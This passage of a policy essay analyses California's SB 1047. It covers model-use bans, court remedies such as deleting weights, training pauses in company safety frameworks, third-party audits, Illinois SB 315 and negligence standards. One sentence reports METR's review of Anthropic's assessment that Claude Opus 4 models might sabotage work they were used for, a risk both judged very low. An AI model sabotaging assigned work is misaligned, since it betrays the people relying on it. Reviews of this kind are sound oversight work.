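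Foley & Lardner noted that the July version banned commercial and public use but did not mention private or non-profit use, which left it unclear whether the ban covered in-house models. The enrolled text resolved this by banning every use except training the model, reasonably evaluating it, or complying with state or federal law. A developer's own engineers could not have used a dangerous model to write the company's software, even if the public had no access to it.

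The drafters also changed the test from an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, in the June text, to an unreasonable risk that it "will", in the enrolled text. The June wording was closer to a capability threshold. The final wording allowed a developer to release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards made the harm sufficiently unlikely.

The ban covered continued use as well as first release, so it also supplied the missing rule for shutdowns. If a developer discovered a serious danger after launch and could not quickly reduce the risk to a reasonable level, it would have had to stop offering the model, whatever conditions it had written into its protocol. The bill's duties did not apply to the extent that they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract.

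### What a court could have ordered

The Attorney General did not have to wait for a disaster to enforce the ban. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, explained in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that a court could order a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute the model, which would have been a court-imposed pause.

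Earlier versions of the bill named harsher court orders. Under the April text, a judge could order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights. The judge could order deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

In its July letter, Anthropic called deletion "an extreme remedy" because it could destroy something that took enormous time and resources to create. The computing for a covered model would have cost more than $100 million, so deleting the model would have cost the developer at least ten times the maximum fine for a first violation. Anthropic proposed "Full Securing" instead. The developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies of the weights and store the remaining copies to a high security standard consistent with best practices.

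Fully securing a model goes further than a full shutdown, which stops copies from running but leaves the files where they are. Its advantages over deletion are not only financial, since researchers could study what had gone wrong and an appeal court could reverse a mistaken order. But someone could steal the stored files, and Anthropic did not design its level 3 security to stop the most capable governments. Deletion would be better for a model so dangerous that even a small chance of such a theft was too much.

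Wiener adopted neither position. The August amendments removed the clause Anthropic disliked, which listed shutdown and deletion as remedies, but kept the general power to grant an injunction and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could arguably still have ordered a developer to delete a model's weights under those words. The campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a high bar.

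### Pausing training

The companies' promises about release were similar to the bill's ban in section 22603(c). Anthropic's conditions for releasing a level 3 model and OpenAI's "medium" limit were easier to apply because they started from test results, whereas a court applying the ban would have had to judge how likely a catastrophe was.

Their promises about training had no counterpart in the enrolled bill. Suppose a model reaches Anthropic's level 3 threshold halfway through training, and the company's security upgrade is six months late:

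- Under the 2023 RSP, Anthropic has to stop training until the security is ready.
- Under the beta Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has to tighten security for a model rated "high" but can carry on developing it. It has to stop only if the model is still "critical" after safeguards.
- Under the enrolled bill, the developer can continue training. It must have reasonable cybersecurity appropriate to the risks, so the Attorney General could argue that it was already breaking the law and ask a court to intervene.

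The April text was closer to Anthropic's rule because it barred developers from starting to train a model if the risk was unreasonable. The enrolled bill required only reasonable care to take "other appropriate measures" against such risks. Developers had to follow their protocols as written, so a pause in training could still have become a legal duty if a developer had listed it in its protocol as a condition for shutdown. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised the developer to leave it out.

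The companies' rules also had exceptions that the ban lacked, such as Anthropic's emergency clause and the discretion of OpenAI's chief executive. Neither company had said its pause would depend on what competitors did until OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. OpenAI then announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

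Anthropic made a larger change with version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The old unilateral pledge had lasted less than two and a half years.

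Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because if one company stops and its rivals continue, a less careful developer may build the dangerous model anyway. But frontier developers are usually close in capability, so a promise to pause only when the company has a significant lead may rarely apply. Anthropic made the change openly and broke no rule, because it was free to withdraw its own promise.

SB 1047 would have applied to Anthropic's Californian competitors as well, which weakens the argument that pausing only helps rivals, though it would not have covered developers beyond the state's reach. Developers also could not have exempted themselves from the law. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause training by amending its protocol, as long as the new version amounted to reasonable care, but it would have needed the legislature to change the ban on use and release.

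## Third-party audits compared with voluntary outside review

Rules about testing and unsafe releases do little good if outsiders can't find out whether a company follows them. SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year and to send the state a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also addressed outside review in their frameworks, but they promised much less.

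### What the auditor had to do

In section 22603(e) of the enrolled bill, the California Legislature told developers to retain a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor had to follow best practices for auditors and the regulations of the Government Operations Agency. The developer had to show the auditor unredacted material where the work required it. The auditor's report had to contain:

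- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any instances of non-compliance, with recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had appointed senior people to ensure compliance and given them enough power
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, under the same rules on redaction, access and record-keeping as for its protocol. The bill set no deadline for publication.

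Under SB 1047, the developer would have redacted its own safety protocol and audit report before publishing them. According to the campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, auditing would help to ensure that companies used redactions appropriately. The auditor could have checked the protocol's redactions by comparing the full and published versions. But the developer would have redacted the audit report after the auditor had finished, so nobody outside the Attorney General's office could have checked those redactions until the next year's audit.

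The bill required an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this section", meaning all of section 22603. The auditor could check whether staff had followed the company's protocol by comparing its records with the document, but also had to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care in its testing and safeguards, whether its cybersecurity was reasonable, and whether it had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that fully followed its protocol could therefore still have received a bad report if the protocol was weak.

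Given the facts in Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance, an auditor checking only adherence would have recorded the three-day delay. An auditor working under section 22603(e) would also have had to ask whether tests that understated the model's abilities amounted to reasonable care. With access to the data, that auditor could have settled how large the shortfall was, on which Anthropic's own accounts differed.

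An auditor under SB 1047 would have found it hard to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides what reasonable care required after somebody has been hurt and both sides have called experts. The auditor would have had to decide before any harm occurred, and in 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities had no equivalent of accounting rules. A nervous auditor might have confined the report to procedures and paperwork, and the wording of the first item it had to cover, "steps to comply", would have made that easier.

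The audit had no pass mark, so a critical report would not have blocked a release. The developer could also have ignored the recommendations. But the Attorney General would have had the report and could have used it to seek a court order against the company.

### How the duty grew

Auditing was a small part of the bill in April 2024. The 16 April text would have required a developer's senior personnel to oversee the protocol by, among other things, conducting audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". The Frontier Model Division would also have set up an optional scheme for accrediting outside bodies, for three years at a time, to certify that developers followed its standards, but no developer would have had to hire one.

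The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill in June to make auditing compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model, so an auditor could have stopped a release by refusing a certificate. Committee staff said that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime", and the state would not have issued licences, but the effect would have been close to licensing.

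A later version of the bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit from 2028, according to the digest on the bill-tracking site Plural Policy. In August, Wiener amended the bill to give the Government Operations Agency responsibility for regulating audits and to make its rules binding, whereas the Division would only have issued guidance. The amended bill also required developers to publish redacted reports instead of sending full ones to the Division.

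The start date moved two years earlier at around the same time, from 1 January 2028 to 1 January 2026. THE Journal still gave the 2028 date on 19 August. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists one further amendment, on 22 August, so the Assembly probably changed the date then.

Audits would have begun in 2026, but the agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its auditing regulations. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations first, and it would not have had its nine members until 2026 at the earliest. Many of the first audits would therefore have had only "best practices for auditors" as a guide, and very few such practices existed.

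### Penalties for auditors and three drafting slips

The bill also provided for fines on auditors, but the clause appears to contain a mistake. Section 22606(a)(3) penalised an auditor for any violation of paragraph (6) of section 22603(e), but for violations of the other paragraphs or the agency's regulations only if they were intentional or reckless. Paragraph (6) requires the developer to publish the report, so an auditor cannot violate it. The rule against an auditor knowingly making a material misrepresentation is in paragraph (7).

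The campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the penalties as applying to auditors who knowingly make material misrepresentations, so the drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7). The mistake would have made little difference, because the rest of the clause covered intentional violations of paragraph (7), which would have included knowing misrepresentation.

The penalty clause is also badly worded. It set a maximum of $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604", $100,000 for a later violation and $10 million in total for related violations. Section 22604 concerns computing clusters, so read literally, the clause gave no separate limit for an auditor's first offence. The drafters presumably meant the $50,000 limit to apply to auditors too.

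The audit duty also contains a wrong reference. It directs auditors to regulations under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code, which deals with computing thresholds, but the auditing regulations are in subdivision (e). A court would probably have corrected all three errors, since the bill was to be read liberally to serve its purposes, but they suggest that the drafters revised the audit provisions in a hurry.

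### The officer's statement

Section 22603(f) also required the developer to submit its own statement of compliance to the Attorney General each year for as long as the model, or any derivative the developer controlled, remained in use. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign it. The statement had to assess the possible critical harms and the risk that the protocol might not prevent them, and explain how the signing officer had verified compliance. It also had to describe the materials the officer had reviewed and any testing done to support the statement, and give contact information for any third parties the officer had relied on.

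After the August amendments, a false statement was no longer perjury, but the campaign's overview noted that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply. The bill would have exempted the protocol and the audit report from the state's public-records law but did not mention the statement, so a journalist could perhaps have obtained a copy unless a general exemption applied.

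None of the company frameworks had an equivalent to SB 1047's requirement to disclose audit reports. Even the reports from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer did not go to the state or the public.

### What the companies promised

In its 2023 RSP, Anthropic gave outsiders a role mainly as testers, such as the experts who would try to get past the safeguards of a level 3 model. It mentioned external audits only in its early thoughts about level 4, where it wrote that audits should make the safeguards verifiable. In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review roughly once a year. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

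As written, OpenAI's beta framework came closer to the bill. It called for independent third parties to audit the risk ratings in its scorecard, either by reproducing the results or by checking the methods. Unlike Anthropic's procedural review, these audits would have tested the substance of the company's safety claims. But OpenAI left the timing to its Safety Advisory Group, its leadership and its board, so it could postpone an audit indefinitely without violating the framework.

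Google DeepMind promised the least. In its first framework, it said it would explore how to involve independent third parties in assessing and reducing risks, and how to alert outside authorities when a model reached a threshold.

The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI gave the board of directors a role, which Section 22603 did not. A board can stop a release, which an auditor under the enrolled bill could not do. But directors are part of the company, and outsiders seldom learn what they were told or decided.

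By the end of 2024, outside testing was well established at OpenAI and Anthropic. METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, had examined OpenAI's models. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. These testers looked for dangerous abilities in particular models and did not check whether the companies had followed their frameworks. None of the three companies had published an independent audit of its compliance. OpenAI dropped the promise of audited ratings from its April 2025 framework and said instead that it would bring in outside testers when it judged that a release needed deeper testing.

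### Anthropic's worry about audits

On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but listed auditing among its remaining concerns. In July it had objected to a state regulator that could issue prescriptive guidance and punish companies for ignoring that guidance before any harm had occurred. The bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division, but Anthropic feared that the auditing rules might bring back some of the same pressure.

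Audits could have turned the Government Operations Agency's non-binding guidance into a standard that developers were expected to meet. For example, the agency might have published guidance on how often to test for biological misuse, which developers would only have had to consider. But the agency would also have written the binding rules for auditors, who would have had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. An auditor with no better standard might have used the guidance as a checklist and reported a developer that tested less often as non-compliant. The Attorney General could then have used the report in court to seek an order.

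Anthropic thought the audit requirement would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but found the wording ambiguous. Both judgments were right. The agency could regulate audits only to ensure "the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process", which concerns how auditors work and gives the agency no obvious power to tell developers how to test. Anthropic also acknowledged that the auditor's recommendations were not binding. But a developer would have found it hard to keep ignoring an auditor's checklist once the Attorney General was reading a critical public report. Anthropic also worried that badly implemented audits might not focus on the core safety questions, which seems at least as likely a failure.

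Anthropic's own letter contains the best argument against its position. Anthropic wrote that many companies evidently thought they needed detailed safety plans, but that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence to these plans" or the results of the tests. It also named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, since an auditor can apply a general duty to new techniques without waiting for a new law. Requiring companies to publish their test results would have solved part of the problem, but someone would still have to examine the unpublished records to check whether a company ran its tests properly or left any out.

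### Where auditing stands in 2026

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the Assembly's privacy committee had added mandatory third-party audits to SB 53, Wiener's next bill. The committee, chaired both times by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had also made audits compulsory in SB 1047. SB 53 became law without the audit requirement.

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the act as a move from transparency to verification, because the earlier laws relied mainly on what developers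 wrote about themselves.

| | SB 1047, enrolled | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers of covered models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before |
| First audits | 2026 | 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| What the auditor checks | All of section 22603, including reasonable care, and internal controls | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and internal controls |
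| Auditor's independence | Left mostly to state regulations | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| What the public sees | A redacted copy of the report | A "high-level summary", within 30 days |

Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with "the Act's obligations" in general, while DLA Piper (2026), partly quoting the statute, limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks. If DLA Piper is right, the auditor checks whether the developer has written the kind of framework the law requires and followed it, but doesn't decide whether the company took reasonable care. Such an audit is easier to do well, but a company with modest safeguards could pass it.

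Illinois's law is more exact than SB 1047 about who may conduct audits. According to Skadden, auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also describes a ban on financial interests, an issue that SB 1047 left to the agency. The ban does not remove the most obvious conflict of interest, since the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

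California has since begun to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that Newsom had signed SB 813, which covers outside organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, which would have regulated audits under SB 1047. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets requirements for the verifiers' expertise, methods and independence.

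Analysing an earlier version of Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that auditors would have to enrol with the agency before carrying out any audit required by state statute. On that definition, the registry would not affect audits of frontier developers until California passed a law requiring such audits. Another analysis of an earlier version, published by the California Legislature, includes a ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, in nearly the same words as paragraph (7) of SB 1047.

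A few outside reviews have appeared without any law requiring them. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 models might sabotage work they were used for. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic had invited the review, which covered only that report. It still offers some evidence that outsiders can judge the substance of a safety case when a company cooperates. Section 22603(e) would have needed auditors to do the same each year for every duty in the section, including at companies that did not want an audit.

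## Reasonable care, with the protocol as evidence

An auditor who thought a developer had failed to take reasonable care could only have reported it. If the Attorney General had then sued, a court would have decided the question for itself. Section 22606(b) of the enrolled bill listed four kinds of evidence for the court to weigh, three of which concerned the developer's protocol. Companies had first written documents of this kind to govern themselves, and the bill would have made them evidence for or against the developer.

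### How negligence works

Reasonable care is a concept from negligence law, the part of tort law that deals with careless harm. Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code contains the state's basic rule. As Senate Judiciary Committee staff summarised it for the April 2024 hearing, people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" as well as for those they cause on purpose.

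Suppose a builder digs a trench across a cycle path and leaves it unlit overnight, and a cyclist rides into it and breaks her arm. To win in court, she has to prove four things:

- The builder owed her a duty of care. Someone who creates a hazard on a public path owes one to the people likely to use it.
- He breached that duty, because a reasonably careful builder would have put up a light or a barrier.
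- The breach caused her injury. If she was looking at her phone, a light might have made no difference.
- She suffered damage. A cyclist who swerved and rode on has nothing to sue for.

Breach is often the hardest to judge, because the law does not require every possible precaution. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If a $5 million safeguard cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 2% to 0.5%, it would prevent $7.5 million in harm on average, and a developer that left it out would look careless. If another $5 million safeguard then cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would prevent only $2 million in harm on average, and a developer could reasonably leave it out.

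In 2024, nobody could have given a court reliable figures like these for an AI disaster, so a court would have relied more on what other AI developers did. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast, although carrying radios was not yet a general custom. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

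SB 1047 would have changed two of the four elements of negligence. It wrote the duty of care into a statute, so developers could not have argued that they owed none. It also removed the need for damage, since a developer that failed to take reasonable care would have violated section 22603 even if nobody was harmed. However, the Attorney General could not have collected a penalty without harm or an imminent threat.

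### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Under the California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer complied with it, either the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. Because this standard applied to the result, a developer could have written the best protocol anyone knew how to write and still have broken the law if that protocol gave too little confidence in that result.

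"Reasonable assurance" is a familiar term in accounting, where auditors give it when they have a high level of confidence, short of certainty, that a company's accounts contain no serious misstatement. They can do this because accountants have had a long time to work out how to check a set of books. Developers in 2024 had no comparable methods for checking a model.

The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which is a standard for conduct. In the enrolled bill, section 22603 applies this standard to five things: the protections in the protocol, the testing procedure, the safeguards before release, the means of tracing a model's actions back to it, and any other appropriate measures against critical harm.

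Nathan Calvin, the sponsors' lawyer, explained the change in the campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every harm. He added that the new wording would keep the focus on testing and reducing risk, and that it was the most common standard in existing tort law. But *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the change as "relaxing the language". Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also thought the new standard more relaxed in his *Guide to SB 1047*.

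The enrolled bill only required developers to consider NIST's guidance, so THE Journal overstated the requirement when it reported that reasonable care included "adherence to NIST safety standards".

Opponents did not think the amendment solved the problem. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for the Assembly vote, a coalition of trade associations asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead if a developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility" that someone would later misuse its model to cause a critical harm. Under negligence law, it can be. Carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some drivers will kill people with them. It is harder to say how much risk is reasonable when the possible harm is mass casualties, and the bill left that to the courts.

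The amendment also did not extend to section 22603(c), which banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban does not mention whether the developer took care. Under a literal reading, a developer that tested diligently but missed a danger could have violated the ban without being negligent. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, but the text does not require that.

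In April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff warned that the bill used "reasonable" in so many definitions and standards that they might be hard to interpret. The staff wanted concrete benchmarks for developers and for the officials who would enforce the law. The list of factors in the August text was the closest the drafters came to providing these benchmarks.

### Whether developers already owed this duty

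Wiener had argued in May that California law already required developers to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agreed. He wrote that if a careless developer's model led to a catastrophe, victims would sue under existing law and probably win, perhaps with very large punitive damages. He thought that after a disaster, the bill would mainly have given courts a protocol and a risk assessment to examine, and the Attorney General a clear right to sue.

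This argument is weakest on the first element of negligence, the duty. In most of the feared cases, a criminal does the damage with a tool the developer supplied, and courts are cautious about holding one person liable for another's crime. The California Chamber of Commerce compared developers to the makers of powerful engines, who cannot guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car around one. Anthropic had argued in its July letter that a court would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But developers can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic inferred that they have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

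Anthropic's distinction is persuasive for a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can train it to refuse, watch how customers use it and close their accounts. It is less persuasive for the Chamber's example of a stranger who fine-tunes a published model on weapons data that the developer had left out, because the developer's main choice there was whether to publish the weights. The engine maker in the Chamber's analogy was also "automatically liable" for any harm, whereas under the August text the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties.

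Existing law may also leave some losses uncovered. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover lost income under negligence law, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A cyberattack that stopped payments for a week might cause mostly this kind of loss. No court had decided a case about an AI-enabled catastrophe by 2024, so supporters who described the duty as settled law were predicting how judges would rule.

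SB 1047 would have left existing law in place, so injured people could still have brought their own negligence suits, and the bill might have helped them. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute aims to prevent, to someone it aims to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption. A victim could have argued that a breach of section 22603 triggered it. If a court had agreed, the bill would have done more than restate the duty of reasonable care.

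### The four factors and the April jury instructions

Section 22606(b) listed the factors a court had to consider whenever it decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. An earlier version of each factor appeared in the April text, which directed the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions and listed five things the Division had to take into account.

| Factor in the enrolled bill | Forerunner in the April text | Main change |
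|---|---|---|
| The quality of the protocol | The protocol's rigor and detail, and the quality of its safeguards and tests for the relevant hazardous capability | Two descriptions became one general word |
| How faithfully the developer implemented and followed it | Whether staff complied, and whether complying might have avoided the particular harm | No mention of the particular harm |
| Whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models | The same three words, applied to rigor and detail | The comparison also covers implementation |
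| The quality and rigor with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed risks of critical harm | Whether it "carefully and rigorously" investigated, documented and measured risks, as far as the state of the art allowed | Adds management of the risks, omits the state of the art |

The wording is too similar to be a coincidence. In July, Anthropic asked for a clause making the quality of a protocol a factor in liability, which probably explains why the drafters put a list of such factors in the bill's enforcement section in August. But the drafters already had the phrases "faithfully implemented" and "inferior, comparable, or superior" in April, so they did not need to borrow them from Anthropic.

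The instructions were at first only for cases brought by individuals whom a model's hazardous capability had injured. The 16 April amendment extended them to any case about a violation of section 22603. They were still only proposals, which the Judicial Council, the body that makes rules for California's courts, could adopt or ignore. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, the factors were part of the law itself.

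The factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer that faithfully followed an excellent protocol could still have lost if the court thought it had ignored an obvious danger, and a trivial breach of the protocol did not rule out a finding of reasonable care. The list was not exhaustive, so a court could also have considered what a further safeguard would have cost or what NIST advised. Section 22606(b) did not give developers a "safe harbour", meaning a stated standard that protects anyone who meets it from liability.

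### Rivals' protocols as the yardstick

The comparison with other developers would have brought industry custom into the law by making each company's protocol part of the standard for the others. This was milder than the April version of the bill, which required developers to implement all "covered guidance", including the practices of comparable companies, because a court could weigh the comparison against the other evidence.

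If the three companies had turned their 2023 and 2024 frameworks into protocols without improving them, no company's protocol would have been the strongest in every area. OpenAI planned the most frequent tests, Anthropic was the most exact about post-training modifications, and Google DeepMind had the most direct thresholds for AI research. A court would have had to decide whether to compare whole protocols or only the parts that dealt with the danger in question. The narrower comparison makes more sense, because a weak cybersecurity test has little bearing on whether a company took reasonable care to prevent a biological attack.

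The phrase "comparably powerful models" also needed interpreting. It was not limited to Californian companies or to models covered by the bill, so a lawyer might have cited a foreign developer's weaker protocol to make a client's look better.

The Attorney General could also have read every covered developer's protocol and audit report without redactions. A defendant would have had only the published copies of its rivals' documents unless the court ordered more disclosure, and its rivals would have opposed that to protect their trade secrets. The defendant might then have had trouble disputing a claim that its rivals did better.

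When courts look to industry custom, the industry usually has many firms. Only a few companies could train a covered model, so one company's decision to strengthen or weaken its protocol would have noticeably changed the standard of care.

### Penalties, damages and court orders

Under the April text, a court could grant an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties had no such condition. By August the drafters had reversed this. The enrolled bill required harm or an imminent threat for penalties and left injunctions subject only to the ordinary rules that courts apply to them. Anthropic (2024) warned Governor Newsom that the Attorney General's broad power to seek injunctions before any harm was "still a vector for overreach".

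The Attorney General could have sought the following from a developer:

- a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one
- an injunction, or a declaration that the developer was breaking the law
- monetary damages, and punitive damages under the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud
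- attorney's fees and costs, and any other relief the court thought appropriate

The penalty became smaller as well as harder to obtain. In April it was a percentage of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labour. By August it was a percentage of the cost of computing alone, at average market prices at the time of training. Penalties could apply only to violations from 1 January 2026.

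The penalty clause covered a violation that caused any death, bodily harm, theft or damage to property, even if the harm was not a critical harm. Mowshowitz's short summary of the bill is therefore too narrow in tying fines to critical harms.

The bill would have voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that passed the liability on to customers. If a group of companies had structured itself to unreasonably avoid liability, a court could have held the affiliates jointly liable.

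### A case with $150 million of computing

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model that turns out to be good at attacking the software that runs water plants. In its protocol, the developer promises to monitor every account automatically for signs of hacking. In March 2026 it releases the model on schedule, although the monitoring does not yet work for business customers. A gang using a stolen business account spends three weeks getting precise instructions from the model, then attacks several water utilities and does $700 million of damage. A rival with an equally powerful model monitors every account and also refuses to help customers it has not vetted with this kind of work.

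The Attorney General's simpler claim would have been that the developer did not implement its protocol as written. The developer had promised monitoring in the protocol but did not do it, so this claim would have required no argument about reasonable care. A claim that the developer did not take reasonable care over its safeguards would have been harder to make, and the four factors would have applied to it.

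The protocol was fairly good, since in it the developer promised to monitor every account, but the developer chose not to implement it, for commercial reasons. The rival had a stronger protocol and carried it out. The developer deserves some credit for investigating the risk and finding the danger in its tests, but it then released the model knowing what might happen. A court would very probably have found that it had not taken reasonable care.

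The developer's best defence would have been that its monitoring failure did not cause the harm. If its monitoring typically caught hackers within two days, working monitoring would probably have stopped a gang that needed three weeks, but it might not have stopped one that got everything it needed in one evening.

The penalty could have reached 10% of $150 million, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30%, or $45 million, for a later one. The bill did not specify whether the two claims would count as one violation or two. If a court had counted the broken protocol as the first and the lack of care as the second, the total could have been $60 million. The clause on auditors and computing clusters capped the total for related violations, but the clause on developers had no such cap.

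These sums are about 2%, 6% and 9% of the damage, so compensation would have mattered far more to the developer than the penalty. The enrolled bill let the Attorney General recover "monetary damages" but did not specify whose losses they covered, whereas the April text had awarded them "to persons aggrieved". Either way, the utilities could have sued for themselves under existing law.

Changing the facts changes the result:

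- If an employee had reported the missing monitoring before any attack, the Attorney General could have asked for an order to fix it. A penalty would have been possible only if the gap was an imminent threat to public safety.
- If the attack had done $40 million of damage, it would not have been a critical harm. The developer would still have broken its protocol and caused damage to property, so the $15 million limit would have applied.
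- If the protocol had never promised to monitor business accounts, the simple claim would have disappeared. The Attorney General would have had to win on reasonable care alone, using the protocol's weakness and the rival's better one.

### What the rule would have rewarded

The last variation is a problem for the bill. The developer that promised less would have been easier to defend than the one that promised monitoring and didn't do it, even though the gang would have done the same damage in both cases.

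Testing schedules give companies a similar reason to promise less. Suppose effective compute grows 64-fold and each scheduled round of tests has a 5% chance of finishing late. A company that promises tests at every doubling has six deadlines and about a 26% chance of missing at least one, while a company that promises them at every fourfold increase has three deadlines and about a 14% chance. The more careful schedule nearly doubles the risk of breaking the protocol. A cautious lawyer might suggest promising the looser schedule and privately keeping to the stricter one, which would not reduce safety but would tell the public less.

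The bill offered some protection against this. A vague or weak protocol would have failed the bill's requirements for checkable commitments and for protections that amounted to reasonable care. The protocol's poor quality would also have counted against the developer, as would a poor comparison with rivals. Anthropic expected that tying liability to a protocol's quality would push companies towards protocols that prevented catastrophes. It thought a law requiring only disclosure might let companies announce very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

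Which pressure would have been stronger depends on how likely companies thought they were to end up in court. Missed deadlines are common and easy to prove, but without harm they would have brought no penalty. A finding of negligence after a catastrophe would be rare but ruinous. A company that took catastrophe seriously would have had good reason to write a strong protocol and accept occasional embarrassing lapses, while one that thought catastrophe far-fetched would have worried more about lapses and written as little as it could.

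The comparison with rivals could also have encouraged developers to imitate each other. A developer with a "comparable" protocol would have had a respectable defence, and going well beyond the others would have cost money for a modest legal benefit. But if one company had gone further, its competitors' protocols would have become inferior, and those competitors would have had to match it or accept more legal risk. That would have given a careful company a commercial reason to publish strict rules. With so few developers, one strict company could have had a large effect. If every protocol had stayed weak, the Attorney General could still have relied on the principle in *The T.J. Hooper*, but would have had no better protocol to cite as an example.

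Damages are also limited as a deterrent because a company can lose no more than it is worth. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost far more than any developer could pay, so the threat of damages gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst cases.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements when a rival is less careful. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

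Under the bill, the careful rival in the water-plant case would have counted against the developer that did less, whereas OpenAI's clause lets the company do less when a rival is careless. OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous model is available, a second one with slightly weaker safeguards adds little danger, and that a company that stays strict may only lose customers to the careless one.

SB 1047 would not have stopped a developer from putting such a clause in its protocol, and using the clause properly would have counted as following the protocol. Confirming that the risk had changed would have helped show careful investigation. The comparison with rivals would have been harder for OpenAI, because it could have taken more care than the careless developer and still less than every company that had not adjusted, and the bill referred to "developers" in the plural.

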